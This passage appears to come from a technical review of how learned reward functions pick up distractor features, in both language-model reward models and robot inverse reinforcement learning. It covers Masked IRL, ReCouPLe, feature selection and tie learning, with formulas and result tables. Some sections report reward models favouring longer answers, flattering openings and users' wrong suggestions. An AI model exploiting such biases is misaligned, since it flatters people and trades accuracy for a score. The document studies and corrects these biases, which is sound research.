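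Spoilers can't explain all of the 26 per cent of original pairs on which the reward model disagreed with people. Where both the old and new reward models disagreed with the human choice, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human only 34 per cent of the time, so some of the human choices may have been noisy.

Mathematics problems allow a stricter test, because a researcher can change an answer's length without changing whether it is correct. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models correct answers averaging 171 words, longer versions averaging 477 words, and incorrect answers of ordinary length. A model that ignores length should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often, whichever version of the correct answer it is given. An older model, from the same family as those in SEAL, chose the correct answer more often when it was long.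 Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, chose it less often when it was long. In the terms of the earlier benchmarks, the weight on length had changed from positive to negative.

Outside such controlled tests, length is harder to classify as a distractor. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses sometimes earn higher scores because they contain more information, so part of the correlation between length and score is legitimate.

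Researchers can also get a clear answer by planting a distractor in the text. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes adding the same flattering opening to 80 per cent of the preferred responses and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. If the additions are independent, the opening appears only in the preferred response in 64 per cent of pairs and only in the rejected one in 4 per cent. A model with no other information would therefore predict preferences better by favouring the opening, although it adds nothing to the answer.

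Fein and colleagues removed much of the length bias by finding a direction in the model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones and subtracting it. In the older model, this reduced the correlation between length and score on a separate benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07. The same approach did not work for agreement with the user. On questions that the models could otherwise answer correctly, they favoured a user's wrong suggestion 24 to 63 per cent of the time, and reducing this also made them less likely to agree with users who were right. As with the spoon's position in Feeding, whether more agreement is better depends on the situation, so neither a fixed bonus nor a weight of zero is right.

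## Marking irrelevant features before fitting the reward

Tien and colleagues could delete Reacher's distractors because they had written the true reward. A robot in someone's home has no list of which features are irrelevant. Most IRL methods infer relevance and reward together from the same demonstrations, as GPIRL does when it learns its kernel weights. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, argue that a learner needs to determine which features are relevant before it works out how they affect the reward. Some researchers have had people teach the relevant features directly, while others have selected them statistically or used a language model to identify them from a person's instructions.

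### Teaching features one at a time

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) ask people to teach each feature separately. To teach the distance from a laptop, a person holds the robot's arm above the laptop and guides it away. The feature's value should fall steadily along this recording, called a feature trace, so each state should score higher than every later one. A trace of 31 states, the average length in their experiments, gives 465 ordered pairs. A neural network learns the feature from these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the feature values of two states instead of the total rewards of two trajectories. A second term in the loss pushes all the traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low one. The reward is a weighted sum of the learned features, and the robot needs only a few demonstrations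 or corrections to set the weights.

Bobu and colleagues included a distractor, the tilt of a coffee cup, in their first set of tests. The robot already had this feature and one other, and a person taught it a third. The true reward gave the tilt a weight of 0 and the other two features a weight of 10 each. The rewards learned from these features were closer to the true reward than those learned by a deep MaxEnt network, regardless of the amount of data.

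These scores cover the whole reward, so they depend partly on how well each method learned the missing feature. The update rule also made the distractor easier to ignore, because only one weight changed each time the person corrected the robot, and just after a lesson this was the weight on the new feature.

In the second set of tests, the robot started with no features and a person taught it only relevant ones, so none of the features was a distractor. When experts taught the features, the method did better than the deep network on rewards that combined two or three features. When 12 novices taught them in a simulator, the method had no reliable advantage. The setup of that comparison favoured the deep network, which learned from expert demonstrations on a real robot.

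Distractors also interfered while the robot was learning the features. A full description of the arm and nearby objects has 97 numbers, and the feature networks often relied on the wrong ones. Bobu and colleagues cut the description to 36 numbers and then trained each feature on either positions or orientations alone. A program that chose between positions and orientations automatically was right in about 85 per cent of experiments.

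### Selecting features statistically

In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) select the most promising features from a list of candidates: the numbers that describe the state, their squares, and the product of each pair. A state described by d numbers has d + d(d + 1)/2 candidates, which is 14 when d is 4.

In the MaxEnt model, the logarithm of a path's probability is a weighted sum of its feature totals, minus a constant. The total for a relevant feature should therefore tend to vary with the path's log-probability. Baimukashev and colleagues estimate this probability from how common the path's states are in the demonstrations. They then rank the candidates by an F-statistic, which for a single feature is

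F = ρ²(n − 2) / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the feature's total and the estimated log-probability, and n is the number of demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations, a correlation of 0.5 gives an F of 66, while a correlation of 0.1 gives an F of 2. MaxEnt IRL then fits weights to the highest-ranked features.

They tested the method on three standard control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging a two-link arm above a given height. The average true rewards were:

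| Features in the reward | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | −847 | 8 | −500 |
| Hand-picked | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| All candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Selected by F-statistic | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| None (policy trained on the true reward) | −157 | 500 | −74 |

Feature selection made a large difference only on CartPole. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that noise or spurious correlations caused the failure when all the candidate features were used. However, they planted no distractors, so the scores can't show whether the discarded features were irrelevant.

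Two features that always match, like size and colour in the box example, get the same F, so the ranking can't separate them. Separating them requires information from outside the demonstrations.

### Reading relevance from an instruction

*Masked IRL* (Hwang et al., November 2025) uses language to identify irrelevant features. A person demonstrates a task and gives an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". The language model GPT-4o reads the instruction and a description of the state, then outputs a relevance mask with a 1 for each part of the state that matters and a 0 for each part that doesn't.

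The state contains 19 numbers:

| Part of the state | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Position of the robot's gripper | 3 |
| Orientation of the gripper, as a rotation matrix | 9 |
| Position of the person | 3 |
| Position of the laptop | 3 |
| Height of the table | 1 |

For the laptop instruction, an accurate mask keeps the six numbers that give the positions of the gripper and the laptop, and marks the other 13 as irrelevant.

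Some instructions are too vague for this. If the person says only "Stay away", another model, GPT-5, first compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path bends around the laptop, the model can rewrite the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop". If the path avoids two objects, the model can return an instruction for each.

A single neural network then learns the rewards for all the preferences. It takes the instruction and the state as input, and the instruction determines how the network scales and shifts each of the 19 numbers before calculating the reward. Hwang and colleagues compare their method with LC-RL, a language-conditioned baseline with the same network but no masks. LC-RL could learn to ignore a number by scaling it to zero, but its training loss doesn't penalize using a distractor that happens to fit the demonstrations.

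### The masking loss

Masked IRL adds a term to the loss that penalises this. During training, it adds random noise to each irrelevant part of the state in turn and measures how much the reward changes:

L_mask = E[ Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) × | r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ) | ]

Here ℓ is the instruction, r is the learned reward, and mⱼ is the mask value for part j. The state s⁽ʲ⁾ is s with part j increased by a random amount between 0 and 1. The sums run over the states in a demonstration and the parts of each state, and E averages over the demonstrations. The factor 1 − mⱼ is zero for a relevant part, so the reward can change freely with that part.

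The full training loss is

J = L_IRL + λ × L_mask

where L_IRL is the usual MaxEnt loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Hwang and colleagues used a λ of 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

Take an invented state with three parts. The gripper is 0.4 metres from the laptop, 0.3 above the table and 0.8 from the person. The instruction is to stay away from the laptop, so the mask is (1, 0, 0). Suppose that the learned reward is currently

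r = 2 × laptop distance − 1 × table height + 0.5 × person distance

which gives 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9. Adding noise to each part separately gives:

| Part | Mask | Noise | New reward | Change in reward | Contribution to loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop distance | 1 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Table height | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Person distance | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The masking loss for this state is 0.7, so with λ = 10 the penalty is 7. A reward of 2 × laptop distance would have no penalty.

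The noise averages 0.5, so if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected loss per state is half the sum of the absolute weights on the irrelevant features. This is the same absolute-value penalty that the Laplace prior applies in MaxEnt/Lp, except that it applies only to the irrelevant features.

That difference solves the problem of the large red box, where an ordinary absolute-value penalty was the same whether the weight went on size or colour. If the mask marks colour as irrelevant, only the colour weight adds to the penalty, so the best solution puts all the weight on size. The noise changes a box's colour value without changing its size, which never happens in the demonstrations.

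The loss covers only a limited range of values, because the noise is added to demonstrated states and raises a value by at most 1. A network could still respond to a distractor at more extreme values, as the reward model in Reacher did when the arm spun.

### Why zeroing the input is more fragile

A simpler way to use a mask is to multiply the state by it, so that every number marked irrelevant becomes zero before it reaches the network. Hwang and colleagues call this explicit masking. The reward then cannot depend on those numbers, which is a problem when the mask wrongly marks a relevant one as irrelevant.

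Suppose the person wants the robot to stay away from the laptop and close to the table, but the language model still returns the mask (1, 0, 0). With explicit masking, the network receives (0.4, 0, 0) whether the gripper is 0.1 or 0.9 metres above the table. The network can't learn to prefer the lower position, however many demonstrations it is trained on.

With the masking loss, the network still receives the height. The mistaken mask penalises the network for using it, but the demonstrations can outweigh the penalty if they clearly depend on height and λ isn't too large. Explicit masking also needs a correct mask for each new instruction after training, whereas a network trained with the masking loss then needs only the instruction and the state.

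### The handover benchmark

The benchmark is a simulated handover in which a robot arm carries a mug past a laptop and a person. The true reward is a weighted sum of five features: the distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the mug's orientation. Of the 242 possible preferences, 50 depend on one or two features, 80 on three and 112 on four or five.

Hwang and colleagues trained the models on 40 preferences and then fine-tuned them on 30 others, using up to ten demonstrations for each. The simulated test therefore measures how well a model adapts to a new preference with a little more training. The score is a win rate, the share of trajectory pairs for which the learned reward is higher for the truly better trajectory. The test used new trajectories, with the objects in new places.

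LC-RL needed an average of 4.7 times as many demonstrations as Masked IRL to reach a similar win rate. Explicit masking needed up to 33 per cent more. Masked IRL did well with as few as five demonstrations per preference.

Hwang and colleagues also replaced the language model's masks with oracle masks derived from the true preference. With oracle masks, both masking methods beat LC-RL. With the language model's masks, Masked IRL kept its advantage, but explicit masking did poorly, especially with more demonstrations. One would expect this if wrong masks hid information in the extra demonstrations.

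An earlier version of the work, *Masked Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Language Conditioned Reward Learning*, gives more direct evidence that the improvement comes from ignoring distractors. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and Bobu used a 9-number state and trained a separate network for each preference, with no instruction as input. The masking loss helped most when only one feature was relevant, and its benefit shrank as the number of relevant features rose to five. The true reward also gets more complex with more relevant features, but both methods were tested on the same rewards, so the gap between them is still informative.

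LC-RL and Masked IRL receive the same instructions, but comparing them tests more than the difference in loss. The language model that writes the masks also has information about what each of the 19 numbers represents, whereas LC-RL has to learn this from demonstrations.

### How accurate the masks were

Hwang and colleagues measured the accuracy of the masks in an experiment with six simple preferences, each of which was to stay close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. Precision is the share of the parts marked relevant that really were. Recall is the share of the relevant parts that the model marked as relevant. The last two columns convert these scores into rough numbers of mistakes for a preference with six relevant parts:

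| Instruction | Precision | Recall | Relevant parts wrongly masked | Distractors left unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

With clear instructions, the language model never masked a relevant part. Its only mistakes were leaving some distractors unmasked, and the reward can still depend on those, as it can in LC-RL. Hiding relevant information therefore can't explain a failure of explicit masking on preferences like these, but it could still explain the poor results in the main experiment, where many instructions covered several features and the masks may have been less accurate.

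Clarifying the ambiguous instructions cut the number of unmasked distractors by more than half but slightly lowered recall. GPT-5 included the right meaning among its suggestions 76.4 per cent of the time. Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a 21.4 per cent higher win rate on new preferences than LC-RL with ambiguous instructions. This result may be slightly inflated, because Hwang and colleagues ran the clarification step five times and trained on the most accurate set.

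### Measuring distraction on a real robot

For the real-robot test, two experts guided an arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations. These covered 50 preferences and 12 object arrangements, with two for each combination. This time the models were tested on new preferences without any fine-tuning.

Most benchmarks in earlier sections infer distraction from a drop in performance. Hwang and colleagues also measure it directly. They add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the irrelevant parts of a state, calculate the reward, and repeat this five times. The variance of the rewards measures how strongly the learned reward responds to distractors, and is zero if the reward ignores them.

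For a weighted sum, the expected variance is the sum of the squared weights on the irrelevant parts. In the three-part example, this is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. If training shrank the two weights to 0.1 and 0.05, the expected variance would fall to 0.0125.

Masked IRL had a much lower reward variance than LC-RL and explicit masking. But the measure favours Masked IRL, which was trained with a masking loss that closely resembles it. Both add noise to irrelevant parts and check whether the reward changes, although the training noise is uniform and affects one part at a time. A low variance therefore shows that the training worked as intended and carried over to new preferences, but it doesn't show that the robot will behave better.

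A useless reward can also score well. A reward of zero everywhere has no variance, and dividing every reward by 10 cuts the variance by a factor of 100 without changing which trajectory is best. A fairer measure would compare the variance caused by noise with the variation in reward between good and bad trajectories.

Hwang and colleagues measured regret as the difference in true reward between the truly best trajectory in the test set and the one with the highest learned reward. Regret is an independent check because neither term in the training loss measures it. Compared with LC-RL, Masked IRL reduced average regret by 59.4 per cent with oracle masks and by 44.8 per cent, about three-quarters as much, with the language model's imperfect masks.

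This test is similar to expected value difference, but the robot can choose only from existing trajectories. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, policy training could produce new behaviour, and it produced the spinning arm. A fixed set of sensible trajectories contains nothing so extreme, so low regret in this test doesn't rule out that kind of failure.

### When the instruction leaves something out

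Masked IRL can mask a feature that matters because the instruction doesn't mention it. Someone who says "Stay away from the laptop" may also want the coffee cup kept upright but consider this too obvious to mention. If the language model masks the gripper's orientation, the masking loss penalizes the reward for depending on it, even if the cup was upright in every demonstration. The benchmark's clear instructions mention the features that matter, so they don't test this case.

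One solution is to let people revise the list of features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken or written corrections to specify the features, and demonstrations to set their weights.

Another is for the robot to ask. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for features that vary widely between demonstrations. If the cup stays within a few degrees of upright every time while the distance to the laptop changes a lot, the person was probably controlling the tilt but not the distance. This doesn't show that the distance is irrelevant, because the person may have been too busy with the cup to think about the laptop. In their model, the probability of a path is proportional to

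exp( β₁θ₁φ₁ + … + βₖθₖφₖ )

where φ is the path's total for a feature, θ is the feature's true weight and β is how much attention the demonstrator paid to it. The demonstrations depend only on the product βθ. A feature that the person doesn't care about (θ = 0) therefore leaves the same evidence as one they neglected (β = 0).

Merker and colleagues decide how much variation is suspicious by simulating robots that either pursue or ignore each feature and recording how much the feature varies in each case. The real robot then tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations that take them into account. In a study with a physical robot arm, these explanations led people to give more informative demonstrations than they did without guidance or after watching the robot's behaviour.

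The method still uses a language model to choose which features to ask the person about, since asking about every irrelevant feature would waste their time. If the model wrongly excludes a feature, the robot won't ask about it.

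## Stated reasons and the colour-swap test

People who compare two items can usually say why they prefer one. In the large red box example, the comparisons leave out that reason. *Masked IRL* gets it from a general instruction, whereas *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) collects a reason with each choice. The latter method also learns from what the person doesn't mention, since someone who says they picked a mushroom for its colour and shape probably didn't care about its weight.

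### Turning a reason into new comparisons

The method keeps the person's choice but swaps the unmentioned features between the two items. If someone picks a large red box over a small blue one and mentions only size, the learner adds a comparison in which a large blue box beats a small red one. The original comparisons did not determine w₁ − w₂, the difference between the weights on size and colour. The added comparison depends on this difference, so the training data now favour size over colour.

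One reason can produce many new comparisons, because the learner can swap any combination of the unmentioned features. If two items differ in m unmentioned features, there are 2ᵐ − 1 new comparisons, or 31 when m is 5. The learner can also query which item is better on each feature, such as which mushroom has the better colour.

Peng and colleagues tested these ideas on mushrooms with six features (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell), each with three possible values. They wrote six reward functions: two that depend on one feature, two that depend on three, and two that depend on all six. A simulated judge answered four types of question:

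| Type of question | Overall choice | Choice on each feature | Names the relevant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | Yes | No | No |
| Feature preference | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pragmatic comparison | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pragmatic feature preference | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last type needed the fewest comparisons to produce an accurate reward, and ordinary comparisons did worst. The gap was largest when only one feature mattered and the other five were distractors. The pairs of mushrooms were random, so the distractors were independent. The experiment measured how much data the reasons save, and it did not include a distractor that always matched the relevant feature.

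Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people and assigned 12 to each type of question except the pragmatic comparison. Each person answered 30 questions, five for each reward function. The results resembled those from the simulation. People who compared the mushrooms on every feature found the task harder, more frustrating and slower than people who made ordinary comparisons. People who also described the important features showed no significant difference on any of these measures, although groups of 12 are too small to rule out a moderate increase.

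The participants received a reward function and learned to calculate each mushroom's score from it, so they already knew which features mattered. The study shows that people can pass on this information, but not that they can identify the true reasons for their own preferences.

Peng and colleagues ran a second test with less tidy language, using descriptions of flight preferences that people had written for an earlier study, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features. On average over 20 reward functions, the method still needed fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning to learn an accurate reward.

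### Turning a reason into a direction

Swapping features requires a list of features that a program can edit, and a camera image doesn't provide one. ReCouPLe (Reason-based Confusion Mitigation in Preference Learning) works without such a list. Hwang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind *Masked IRL*, presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their paper contains the example of the red and blue boxes.

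ReCouPLe represents trajectories and sentences as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that can be treated as points or directions in a shared space. An existing language model, T5, converts the task description into an embedding θ and the stated reason into an embedding ψ. These stay fixed. Training changes only the encoder, a network that converts a trajectory τ into an embedding φ. The reward is

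r = φ · θ

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that lies along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ∥ = ( φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖² ) ψ  and  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥ · θ and r⊥ = φ⊥ · θ. Training pushes the model to explain the person's choice through r∥.

Take an invented example in two dimensions, with ψ = (1, 1) and θ = (1, 0). Trajectory A picks up the large red box and has the embedding (3, −1). Its dot product with ψ is 2, and ‖ψ‖² is also 2, so φ∥ = (1, 1) and φ⊥ = (2, −2). This gives r∥ = 1 and r⊥ = 2. Trajectory B picks up the small blue box and has the embedding (0, 0), so both of its rewards are zero. The table compares this encoder with one that ReCouPLe would prefer:

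| | First encoder | Second encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of A | (3, −1) | (5, 1) |
| Embedding of B | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |
| r∥ for A and B | 1 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| r⊥ for A and B | 2 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Total reward for A and B | 3 and 0 | 5 and 2 |

The total rewards differ by 3 under both encoders, so ordinary preference learning does not favour either. But suppose r∥ responds to size and r⊥ to colour. After a colour swap, the first encoder would give the large blue box a reward of 1 and the small red box a reward of 2, so the robot would wrongly pick the small one. The second encoder would still give them 5 and 2.

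Two losses favour the second encoder. The reason loss applies the Bradley-Terry model to r∥ alone, and falls from 0.31 to 0.05 in this example. The other is a consistency loss, which has two versions. The equality version, ReCouPLe-EC, penalises any difference in r⊥ between the two trajectories:

L_eq = ( r⊥(A) − r⊥(B) )²

This is 4 for the first encoder and 0 for the second. The inequality version, ReCouPLe-IC, only encourages the difference in r∥ to exceed the difference in r⊥. If the person prefers A, and Δ stands for A's reward minus B's, it is

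L_ineq = −log σ(Δr∥ − Δr⊥) − log σ(Δr)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The second term is the ordinary preference loss. The total is 1.36 for the first encoder and 0.10 for the second.

The equality version suits pairs that differ only in the stated reason. It is too strict if the preferred trajectory is also smoother or faster, because it penalises any reward for those qualities. A further penalty, applied when r∥ makes up too large a share of the total reward, stops the encoder from putting everything along the reason.

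### Swapping the colours

Hwang and colleagues built four tasks in the robot simulator ManiSkill. Each scene contains a large cube and a small one, and the robot has to pick up, push, place or pull the large one. In training, the large cube is always red in Pick and Pull and always blue in Push and Place. At test time, the colours are swapped.

In one set of experiments, the learner receives each cube's colour, size and position as numbers, in random order so that the order doesn't reveal the right cube. In another, it receives 128 × 128-pixel images. Each training pair contains one trajectory that handles the large cube and one that handles the small cube. A program always chooses the large-cube trajectory and gives the reason "the cube is larger". The first set of experiments used 1,000 pairs per task and the second used 500.

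The comparison includes three baselines:

- BT fits the Bradley-Terry model to one task at a time.
- BT-Multi fits it to several tasks together, with the task descriptions as input.
- RFP (reason-feature preference) also receives the reasons. It adds a Bradley-Terry loss on φ · ψ, which encourages the preferred trajectory to score higher along the reason.

Reward accuracy is the percentage of held-out pairs in which the preferred trajectory gets the higher reward. After the swap, a reward based only on size would score 100 and one based only on colour would score 0. With numerical inputs, the accuracies before and after the swap were:

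| Method | Pick (2 tasks) | Place (2 tasks) | Pick (4 tasks) | Push (4 tasks) | Place (4 tasks) | Pull (4 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT (one task) | 98 → 54 | 100 → 83 | 98 → 54 | 100 → 99 | 100 → 83 | 100 → 87 |
| BT-Multi | 95 → 60 | 100 → 82 | 99 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 84 | 100 → 91 |
| RFP | 94 → 62 | 100 → 80 | 99 → 70 | 98 → 98 | 100 → 81 | 70 → 91 |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 99 → 82 | 100 → 94 | 100 → 77 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 88 | 100 → 86 |
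| ReCouPLe-IC | 97 → 63 | 100 → 81 | 99 → 60 | 99 → 100 | 99 → 81 | 99 → 87 |

With images, they were:

| Method | Pick (2 tasks) | Push (2 tasks) | Pick (4 tasks) | Push (4 tasks) | Place (4 tasks) | Pull (4 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT (one task) | 83 → 17 | 100 → 61 | 83 → 17 | 100 → 61 | 98 → 46 | 100 → 5 |
| BT-Multi | 87 → 17 | 100 → 67 | 87 → 53 | 100 → 87 | 99 → 83 | 100 → 59 |
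| RFP | 85 → 29 | 99 → 81 | 87 → 81 | 100 → 97 | 99 → 95 | 100 → 83 |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 98 → 71 | 100 → 99 | 98 → 96 | 100 → 100 | 99 → 100 | 100 → 98 |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 94 → 43 | 100 → 93 | 96 → 96 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 99 | 100 → 99 |

All figures are averages over three training runs. The abstract's claim of up to 1.5 times the baselines' accuracy matches the result for Pick with numerical inputs, where ReCouPLe-EC scored 82 and single-task BT scored 54. ReCouPLe-EC scored 1.3 times as high as RFP on that task. With four tasks and numerical inputs, the average after the swap was 88 for ReCouPLe-EC, 86 for BT-Multi, 85 for RFP and 82 for ReCouPLe-IC, so the method made little difference there, but the gains were much larger with images.

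### What the comparison with RFP shows

Single-task BT can only rely on its built-in bias to choose between size and colour, so its failures are expected. This bias often favoured size with numerical inputs, but usually favoured colour with images, most strongly in Pull.

RFP is a more informative baseline because it receives the same reasons. It averaged 71 after the swap on the two tasks with numerical inputs, the same as BT-Multi. With images, it beat BT-Multi by 13 points with two tasks and by 18 with four. Reasons can therefore help even without the projection, but ReCouPLe-EC scored higher than RFP.

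The formulas suggest where the extra improvement comes from. Substituting φ∥ into r∥ gives

r∥ = (φ · ψ) × (ψ · θ) / ‖ψ‖²

The last factor is fixed for a given task and reason. If it is positive, ReCouPLe's reason loss trains the same score as RFP's extra loss, on a different scale. ReCouPLe's main addition is the consistency loss. When Hwang and colleagues removed it, accuracy after the swap in the two-task experiment with numerical inputs fell from 87 to 73, close to RFP's 71. The reason loss, which specifies the direction that should explain the choice, was apparently not enough without the consistency loss, which penalises other explanations.

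The equality version beats the inequality version partly because of how the pairs were made. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues explain in an earlier workshop version, *Causally Robust Preference Learning with Reasons*, that both trajectories in an image-based pair follow nearly the same movements and differ mainly in which cube the robot handles. People comparing real trajectories would rarely get pairs this closely matched.

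RFP is also weaker than the method it adapts, because it doesn't create new comparisons by swapping features. Hwang and colleagues say that their setting lacks the explicit features this requires. That is true of the images, but the numerical inputs include each cube's size and colour. A program could have swapped the two colours in every training pair and left the recorded choice unchanged. Doing so would have given those experiments a stronger baseline.

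### Does the meaning of the reason matter?

T5's embedding of "the cube is larger" has no built-in connection to cube size in the simulator, so the encoder has to learn that connection from the comparisons. If the encoder trained only on Pick, where the large cube is always red, it could represent redness along the reason's direction and still satisfy every loss.

Training on several tasks makes it harder for a model to learn colour instead of size. Every experiment with reasons combined tasks in which the large cube was red, such as Pick, with tasks in which it was blue, such as Place, and gave the same reason in all of them. If the model represented redness along the reason's direction, it would predict the choices correctly in Pick but not in Place, whereas size would predict them correctly in both. BT-Multi trains on the same trajectories, but its reward depends on the task description,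 so it can learn to favour red in Pick and blue in Place.

The experiments therefore show that ReCouPLe can use a shared reason to find what several tasks have in common, but not that the reason's meaning affects what it learns. A meaningless sentence attached to every comparison might have worked almost as well, if its embedding was similarly related to those of the task descriptions. To test this, a researcher could train on Pick alone, once with the reason "the cube is larger" and once with "the cube is red", and check whether the learned reward changes accordingly. Hwang and colleagues don't report any single-task run with reasons.

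The meaning of the words probably matters more when people phrase the same reason differently. Hwang and colleagues replaced the single reason with 16 variants per task, including "object is larger" and "smaller cube is not picked". ReCouPLe-EC's accuracy after the colour swap rose from 82 to 87 on Pick and from 94 to 97 on Place. T5 tends to give similar sentences similar embeddings, which may have helped the encoder treat the variants as one reason.

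With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, ReCouPLe-EC scored 78 on Pick and 94 on Place, almost the same as with reasons for all of them. Its accuracy on Pick also rose with more comparisons, from 73 with 200 per task to 91 with 2,000. Hwang and colleagues write that the baselines quickly reached a ceiling, but RFP rose from 54 to 76 over the same range, a slightly larger gain. More data can help here because the colours are reversed between tasks.

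### Several reasons and a new task

Hwang and colleagues also tested ReCouPLe on Meta-World, another set of simulated robot tasks, where choices have more varied reasons. The true reward is a sum of components, such as gripping a puck or moving it towards the goal. A program labels the trajectory with more total reward as preferred, then picks one component at random as the reason, favouring those that contributed most to the difference. If three components contributed 2, 1 and 0 units, the program would pick them 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. It states the reason with a sentence prepared for that component, such as "lifts puck cleanly". As in ManiSkill, none of the reasons came from people.

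In one experiment, the background colour was the distractor. The preferred trajectories in Push always had a blue background and the others a grey one, while Push-Wall, a version of the task with an obstacle, had the opposite pattern. After the colours were swapped, the accuracies were:

| Method | Push | Push-Wall |
|---|---|---|
| BT | 23 | 11 |
| BT-Multi | 37 | 23 |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 71 | 76 |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 79 | 90 |

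The inequality version did better this time, as expected for pairs that differ in several ways. The results don't include RFP, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the reasons and how much from ReCouPLe's use of them.

Another experiment tested transfer to a new task without a planted distractor. The methods trained on Push, Push-Wall and Pick-Place-Wall, with 2,000 pairs each, and judged trajectories from Pick-Place. BT-Multi and RFP both scored 55 per cent, little better than guessing, while ReCouPLe-EC scored 66 and ReCouPLe-IC scored 63. With only 100 test pairs, each score has a sampling error of about 5 points.

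RFP did much better in the workshop version, where the held-out task was Push and there were 4,000 training pairs per task. BT-Multi scored 33, RFP 70, ReCouPLe-EC 72 and ReCouPLe-IC 79. Most of the improvement came from adding the reasons in any form, so how much the projection helps seems to depend on which task is held out.

### From rewards to policies

Hwang and colleagues tested each learned reward by using it to score recorded trajectories of mixed quality, then training policies on the scored trajectories. This is offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from recordings without trying out new behaviour.

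In the colour-swapped ManiSkill tasks, ReCouPLe's rewards generally led to higher success rates than BT-Multi's and RFP's, with the clearest advantage in Pick and Pull. The Pull result is surprising because ReCouPLe was slightly less accurate than both baselines on that task. Both versions of ReCouPLe also beat simply copying the recorded behaviour. On the new Meta-World task, Hwang and colleagues report policy performance up to twice that of the baselines.

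Across the Meta-World results, accuracy on the new task correlated with policy success at 0.92. Tien and colleagues had found that high accuracy could accompany very poor behaviour, but they measured accuracy on comparisons similar to the training data. Offline training is also a less demanding test than theirs, because it discourages behaviour that the recordings don't contain, such as the spinning arm.

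### Human reasons and other ways to break the match

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare 350 pairs of simulated off-road drives and tick reasons for their choices, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". Their network predicts both the choice and the reasons, but as in RFP, the reward can still use other features. Adding the learned reward to the ordinary task reward raised the success rate from 67.5 to 77.5 per cent. That comparison measures the benefit of the whole human reward, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the reasons, and the test had no planted distractor.

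People may also need help noticing what matters. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) extend their use of explanations from demonstrations to comparisons, and choose comparisons that focus on the uncertain features. In simulation, this choice beat a standard method by up to 30.8 per cent when there were few questions. In a user study, the choice of comparisons and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and combining them improved it further.

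For language models, some researchers use reasons given by a machine instead of a person. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2026), a language model lists the qualities that should determine which answer is better. If the list omits a quality that people care about, the reward model may learn to ignore that quality, much as a wrong mask can hide a relevant feature in *Masked IRL*.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use no reasons at all. They add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in an irrelevant feature, and choose the winner of each at random. In the box example, a tie might consist of a large red box and a large blue one. If the other comparisons fix w₁ + w₂ at 3, the average loss on the tie is

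−½ [ log σ(w₂) + log σ(−w₂) ]

The value is 1.55 when all the weight is on colour, 0.95 when the weights are equal and 0.69 when all the weight is on size, so the tie favours size.

The designer still has to know how to change the irrelevant feature without affecting quality. Moya and colleagues show that a tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally. They therefore select either the ties where the scores differ most or those with the largest estimated effect on the model's reliance on the irrelevant feature. Both methods needed fewer ties than random selection to reduce that reliance by about the same amount.
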